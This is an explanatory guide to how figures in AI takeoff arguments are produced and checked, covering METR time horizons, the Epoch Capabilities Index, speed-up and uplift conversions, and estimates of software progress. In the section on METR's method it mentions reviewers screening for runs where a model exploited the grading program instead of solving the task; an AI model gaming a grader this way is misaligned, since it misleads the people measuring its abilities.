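# Where the Numbers in AI Takeoff Arguments Come From, and How to Check Them

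## What takeoff figures claim and how they are built

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The main dispute is whether that period would last decades, years or months. An intelligence explosion, at the fast end, is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a case in which years' worth of advances arrive within months or less.

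The idea is older than any of the figures. In 1966 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay on what he called ultraintelligent machines. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. This argument needs no data, but it leaves open how strong the feedback loop is. Engineers have long used better chips to design better chips without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues list obstacles that could weaken the loop in AI research: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Whether the loop is strong enough to overcome these obstacles is a question of size, which is why economists' growth models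 entered the debate. Their parameters include the returns to research (r), which governs whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does all the research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

The numbers now have practical consequences too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold once it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. The difference between 1.7 and 2.1 times that pace could therefore determine whether Anthropic meets the threshold.

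### Four figures of four kinds

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a given rate of growth. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about 4.5 months for training efficiency. On that estimate, the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability halves about every 4.5 months through better software alone.

A speed-up factor compares two rates of progress. The most discussed one of late 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, roughly those a computer can grade.

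Other takeoff figures are probabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Their figure is a judgement they made after looking at several models and extrapolations. Nobody can check it against a measurement, and even seeing whether such AI arrives before 2028 would not show that a probability of, say, 50% had been right.

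The workforce size comes from dividing one count of tokens (the chunks of text that language models produce) by another. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens per day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The division gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI of expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If an expert-level system needed ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the workforce would shrink tenfold. The article's main text gives the range as "at least millions" and keeps the condition about running costs, but that condition may be missing where the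 figure is repeated elsewhere.

### Doubling times and yearly growth

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run AI systems or to do research experiments. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency. A company that trains with three times the compute, using methods twice as efficient, has six times the effective compute.

Some authors report doubling times and others report yearly growth. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

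| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 256-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |

After three years, a doubling time of 4.5 months gives a result eleven times as large as a doubling time of 8 months. The rows for 7 and 3 months also correspond to published figures, which Chan and colleagues give as the earlier and more recent doubling times of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time.

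Effective compute is training compute multiplied by training efficiency, so their growth factors multiply too. Suppose training compute triples in a year while training efficiency grows 6.3-fold. Effective compute then grows about 19-fold. At these rates, training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months and effective compute about every 2.8 months. Someone who quotes a doubling time for "AI progress" without naming the quantity could mean either.

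"Twice as fast" can also mislead, because doubling a growth rate halves the doubling time and squares the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every 9 months grows 2.5-fold in a year, and at twice the rate it grows 6.3-fold.

### Level, rate and change in rate

If an index of AI ability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, the rate of progress has doubled, but the index has risen only 30%, to 130. If it then gains 20 points every year, progress continues at the faster rate but stops accelerating. An intelligence explosion would require gains that keep growing, to something like 40 points the following year and 80 the year after, or gains of 20 points in less and less time.

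The same holds for exponential growth. A constant doubling time, however short, means steady growth in the relevant sense, and only a shrinking doubling time shows acceleration. Training efficiency that rose 6.3-fold every year for a decade would therefore not be accelerating.

METR's "twice as fast" refers to a change in the rate that has already happened, and does not by itself show whether the rate will change again. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, takes the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research. Davidson takes it as only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it.

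Acceleration does not imply sudden jumps either. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate assumptions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They expect AI ability to rise without large leaps as compute and research effort rise gradually, but they set no limit on how fast it might rise per calendar year. If AI made those inputs grow quickly, progress could be smooth relative to the inputs and still very fast in calendar time.

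### Researcher uplift and overall speed-up

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a human researcher's useful output. Overall speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than before. Overall speed-up is normally smaller than researcher uplift because progress also depends on compute, which a coding assistant doesn't increase.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, gives a worked example. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gives no help with the other half. In a standard economic model the uplift is then the square root of 8, about 2.8. To get from there to the pace of research as a whole, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts with an exponent of 0.55 and compute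 with 0.45. Raising 2.83 to the power of 0.55 gives 1.77. So "8 times", "2.8 times" and "1.8 times" can all describe the same company in the same quarter. (Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the modelling, and that AI may simply write wordier code.)

Cotra, also at METR, runs the calculation backwards, from faster AI progress to the uplift to labour. If software has made overall capabilities advance twice as fast, and growth in training compute has not sped up, then software must be advancing perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally in producing software advances, the uplift to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks a tenfold uplift is more likely by now, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

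Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress differ by about a factor of ten. Kwa's figure is about 3.5, and Cotra's starts at 4 to 9. Part of the gap between these two comes from different definitions of pace. Greenblatt's formula gives the pace of software progress, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, whereas Cotra's "overall" pace also includes training compute. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, or an uplift of about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate on the ground that so large an uplift would do much more than double the pace. A speed-up calculated from an uplift figure, or the reverse, is therefore no more reliable than the formula used to convert it.

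### From measurement to headline

Most takeoff figures are produced in several steps. Someone measures something, fits an estimate to the measurements, uses the estimate as a parameter in a model, and runs the model forward to get a projection. Someone then summarizes the result in a sentence, which leaves only the headline figure. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows each of these steps.

Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one number per model, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised. METR then estimated how fast these numbers were rising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

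An uncertainty interval of this kind is a range with a stated probability, and it covers only the sources of error that the analysis models. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, which is outside the interval. METR judged that no value from 1.3 to 3 would be surprising. An interval can also be so wide that the central number means little. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

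Lifland and colleagues then took an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from the report and used it as a parameter. That figure agrees with METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have bought more research compute as its researchers got faster. The same arithmetic would then give a speed-up of less than 1.5.

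Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7 into their simulation model and got a median date of February 2027 for AI that a company would choose over the best human research team. When they also required the model to match a lower speed-up in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They concluded that such AI will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the title of their post, they wrote that it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. The title leaves out the condition and forecasts an intelligence explosion rather than automated researchers.

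News coverage also lost qualifiers, though each slip was small on its own. Chan and Huamani (2026) open their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, with the statement that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. They mention only further down that this applies to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because Epoch AI, which also found an acceleration, warned that tasks with answers that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. The summary of the same story in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* omits both the restriction and the word "around". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels the range of 1.3 to 3 "CI", for confidence interval, which presents METR's judgement as a statistical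 result.

### Who produces the figures

A few organisations supply most of the numbers. Epoch AI maintains the capabilities index and estimates how fast software improves. METR measures time horizons and has examined companies from the inside. Forethought analyses the feedback loop, the AI Futures Project builds simulation models and scenarios, and the AI companies publish selected records of their own. These groups rightly reuse one another's work, so the number of citations is a poor guide to how much evidence there is.

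The supplement to Chan and colleagues takes its workforce size, its doubling time for training efficiency and its value for the returns to research from three separate 2025 publications. Anson Ho is an author of all three, so the citations are not independent checks, though this is no criticism of Ho, since few others have done the work. Similarly, Epoch AI tested for an acceleration using its own index and METR's time horizon, among other measures, so citing Epoch AI's result alongside METR's trend counts some of the data twice.

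Within a week of METR's assessment, someone searching for the claim would have found seven publications by different people: the Associated Press, Bot Mutiny, Cotra, Mowshowitz, Davidson, the AI Futures Project and Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Some included their own analysis, but all seven relied on the same estimate from one company's data.

Outsiders can do little about this for now, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data are mainly benchmark results, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. The paper calls for records of how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff. METR did see internal data at Anthropic, but Anthropic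 then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

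## Trends in test scores

Benchmark results are the main public evidence on how fast AI is improving. Arguments about takeoff draw mostly on two series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but how much faster depends on which tasks, models and curves the analyst chooses.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks (228 in the January 2026 version), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether a solution passes. The easiest, such as a factual question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the hardest, which takes about 30 hours and involves repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot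 so that it follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip.

METR then measures how long each task takes a human. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

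The models attempt the same tasks. METR connects a model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this setup on a few practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each test task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the grading program instead of solving the problem. The time the model takes does not affect the result.

For each model METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

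log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means the odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and *t* = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one. Suppose a model's odds halve whenever the task length doubles, and its 50% horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, and its chance of success on an eight-hour task is 20%. Real curves can be much flatter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and only one hour at 80%.

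METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, and METR thinks they probably overstate what an expert who already knew the project would need.

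### The doubling time

To get a trend, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

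In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 of its 33 models.

| Models in the fit | Old suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, with old scores for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
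| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. METR gives none for the fits that start in 2024, which people most often quote as evidence of acceleration. The lines are also fitted to only 17 record-setting models in the old series and 11 in the new one.

On the revised suite, the recent doubling time is 4.3 months or 2.9 months, depending on the starting year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, gives a figure of about 3.5 months, which means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with threefold under the old trend. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which also works out to a doubling every 3.5 months.

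Some of the extra speed came from the new tasks. On the revised suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But the revision can't explain the whole change, because the old suite already showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 196 days overall.

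METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks, groups of related tasks and runs. The intervals show how much the result might change with a different sample of similar tasks. They don't account for errors in the human completion times or for differences between these tasks and other work.

### Near the top of the range

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain to set an upper limit on the estimate. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have moved that model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

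Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came even closer to the limit. METR added it in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Despite the words "at least", the horizon could be below 16 hours, since the interval starts well below that. The upper end of the interval is far beyond the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For this one model, the interval spans 2.7 doublings, or more than nine months of progress at the faster rate.

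Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long people take to do them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Four attempts would cost $32,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part. Even in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

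METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), addresses this problem, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR introduced tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The new tasks extend the range, but a horizon of several weeks based on estimated human times is weaker evidence than a horizon of one hour based on measured human times.

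### Extending the line

Takeoff arguments usually include a date, which requires extending the trend. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the trend itself speeds up. A common milestone is a horizon of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The table gives the time needed to reach the milestone from 16 hours and from both ends of the interval.

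| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a 7-month doubling | Months at a 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 | 15 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 | 12 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 | 6 |

The choice of success rate matters just as much. Based on Todd's two figures for Claude Opus 4.6, at the faster rate, a work-month is about 13 months away at 50% success and 26 months away at 80%. The right choice depends on the use. A company that can easily check the output may be content with 50%.

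All of these numbers depend on the doubling time staying constant. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning's share of their computing budgets at the same pace. Much of the recent gain came from this method, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Todd reports the opposite expectation, that a model able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too, so horizons would eventually grow faster than exponentially. A reader of his post objected that junior developers who handle multiweek tasks well cannot necessarily run projects lasting years. The fitted line cannot resolve this disagreement, because all its data come from shorter tasks.

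A forecast by Cotra shows how much an extrapolation depends on the years used to fit the trend. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra extended the long-run trend and got somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for the faster recent trend, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of 3.5 months would have given 54 hours after a year.

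### Errors in the human times

Critics quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* object that METR's human testers are a small and biased sample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much this could matter by rerunning the analysis with uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

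The horizons themselves were less robust. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

The two results are consistent because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. It still changes any projected date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one. An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data cannot test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster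 than the chart shows.

### The choice of curve

METR fits one curve to each model's successes and failures and another to the growth of horizons over time, and critics have questioned both. *How to game the METR plot* points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures lowered the whole curve. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a few of them could determine a headline figure.

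METR accepts that the fitted curve affects its horizon estimates. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one error in the fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The correction probably explains why some sources give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours and others 12.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They instead fitted one flexible curve for all models, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and elsewhere it rises in nearly a straight line. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

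This matters for the supposed acceleration because, by Lee's figures, horizons rose across the flat stretch between March 2023 and December 2024, from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore reflect an easy part of the test. But growth was at least as fast afterwards. Horizons rose from o1's 40 minutes to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 fourteen months later, doubling every 3.4 months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, they doubled every 4.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

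METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because the data show no slowing yet, so small changes in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. The comparison also ended before most of the faster growth, which Epoch AI's tests address.

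### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI combines results from 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a plain average of scores would mean little. Epoch AI uses item-response theory instead, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in this way and put on the same scale as the ECI:

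*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here *p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

These calculations determine only the relative distances between models, so the choice of scale is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Zero has no special meaning, so the scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In this kind of statistical model, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor whether it starts at 130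 or 140. But the two gains may not be equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

The time horizon is measured in a unit that people understand. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI lacks such a unit but can combine many different benchmarks. The two measures still have a similar structure, because the logarithm of the time horizon corresponds to ability in the ECI. Steady growth in ECI points therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time for horizons.

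The early scores are much less certain than the recent ones. In Epoch AI's table GPT-4 has 125.8 points with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7, while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 154.0 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Any comparison of the old pace with the new one depends on those early scores. (Anthropic's internal version of the index probably uses a larger set of tests, so its scores need not match the public ones.)

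### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. METR's time horizons also sped up, growing 40% faster from October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader test. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve will always match past data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated.

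On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit the scores worse than curves that allow for acceleration. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single line fit best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not directed their training at such a restricted setting. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

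These analyses put the speed-up at 1.4, 1.9 or 2 to 3 times. The first two figures come from measuring a break at one date in the record scores, whereas the last comes from comparing two kinds of model. The cause is less certain than the break. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. Companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around that time, and Epoch AI does not try to separate these changes.

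An intelligence explosion would require progress that keeps accelerating, and the data don't settle whether AI progress is doing so. Two straight lines, representing a single switch to a faster but constant pace, predicted the data about as well as several curves whose pace keeps rising, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate.

### Work that is hard to grade

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to benchmarks outside software and found doubling times of two to six months in other intellectual fields, though the absolute time horizons differed. This suggests that the trend is not limited to programming. It is weaker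 evidence about tasks that are hard to grade, because these benchmarks also have definite answers, and many have less reliable data than METR's own.

METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the scoring covers the whole work and not just what a program can check. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

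The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from a single point in time, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own research work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because the comparison does not use horizons that METR measured. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmarks by a constant five doublings, which is 18 months at the faster rate or 35 at the slower.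 But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and horizons on AI research, the work that matters most to takeoff, will take longer to double than the benchmark trend implies.

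## Estimates of how fast AI software improves

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because algorithms and data get better. Arguments about an intelligence explosion depend mainly on algorithms and data, which together count as software. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better hardware usually takes years to build. But estimates of how fast software improves are extremely uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

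### Separating software from compute

A company that matches the performance of a two-year-old model with a tenth of the training compute has raised training efficiency tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Companies rarely publish such comparisons. They usually train each new model with more compute, newer algorithms and different data, so analysts have to work out how much each change contributed.

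A simple way to do this is to fit an equation to many models:

ability = *a* log₂ *C* + *b* *t* + constant

Here *C* is training compute, *t* is the release date in years, *a* is the ability gained from doubling compute, and *b* is the ability gained from a year of software progress. Training efficiency therefore doubles *b*/*a* times a year.

Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year while their compute grows fourfold, which is two doublings. If each doubling adds 2 points, compute accounts for 4 points and software for the other 6. Those 6 points are equivalent to three more doublings, so training efficiency grows eightfold a year. If each doubling adds 3 points, software accounts for only 4 points, and training efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. When the newest models are also the ones with the most compute, it is hard to tell from the data which estimate is right.

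The data are also limited. Analysts need each model's compute, ability and release date, but companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some analysts avoid the equation by picking one level of ability and drawing a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Such a line may have only a few points, and Epoch AI mentions one that implied growth of 30,000-fold a year.

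### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted text from two standard collections, and fitted a more elaborate version of the equation above. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Training efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over ten years, the ends of that range compound to 380-fold and 17 million-fold. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

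This method treats software quality as depending only on the date, which assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms and data at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that they don't, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. At that limit, an 8-month doubling time would become six years. Epoch AI's post, written by a coauthor of the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating.

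*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure of ability than text prediction. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, much as the ECI does. The scores require no assumption about how ability grows with time or compute, but using them to estimate training efficiency requires an estimate of each model's compute.

This paper is the source of the 4.5-month doubling time that matters for Chan and colleagues' claim of a tenfold faster pace. That doubling time is just outside the 2024 interval, though Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The two papers measure ability differently and cover different models, so the shorter doubling time is weak evidence that software progress has sped up.

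Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of 10-fold growth a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The guess is higher than most formal estimates partly because it includes post-training, in which models learn to reason and follow instructions after their initial training on text. There is too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend. As a rough check, the post compares GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models that took about the same compute to train. The newer model's better score on a general-knowledge test implies growth of 2- to 5-fold a year.

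### Better data or better algorithms

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a gap. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by stronger models. An early example of a model learning from a stronger one is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so this kind of saving helps a company catch up more than it helps the leader.

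Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by training their own models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP), better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

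Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on algorithms mattered little. Many changes to model design kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs can't show. Better data may also matter less for big models, which have room to learn from low-quality text as well.

Companies can measure efficiency in a similar way, by training several models of increasing size and drawing a curve through the results. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) makes this comparison with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. By its own measurements, Magic needed 45 times less compute to match that model at predicting research papers, 48 times less for private code, and 127 times less for worked mathematics problems. The efficiency gain between the same two training methods therefore depends heavily on the text used for the test.

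Progress can also come in large steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, many earlier changes had each cut the time by a few percent or less. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that one new method then cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Gains found at that size may not carry over to models that train for months.

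### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates assume that a software improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is wrong for the most important improvements.

They first removed well-known innovations from a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 regression implied 22,000-fold.

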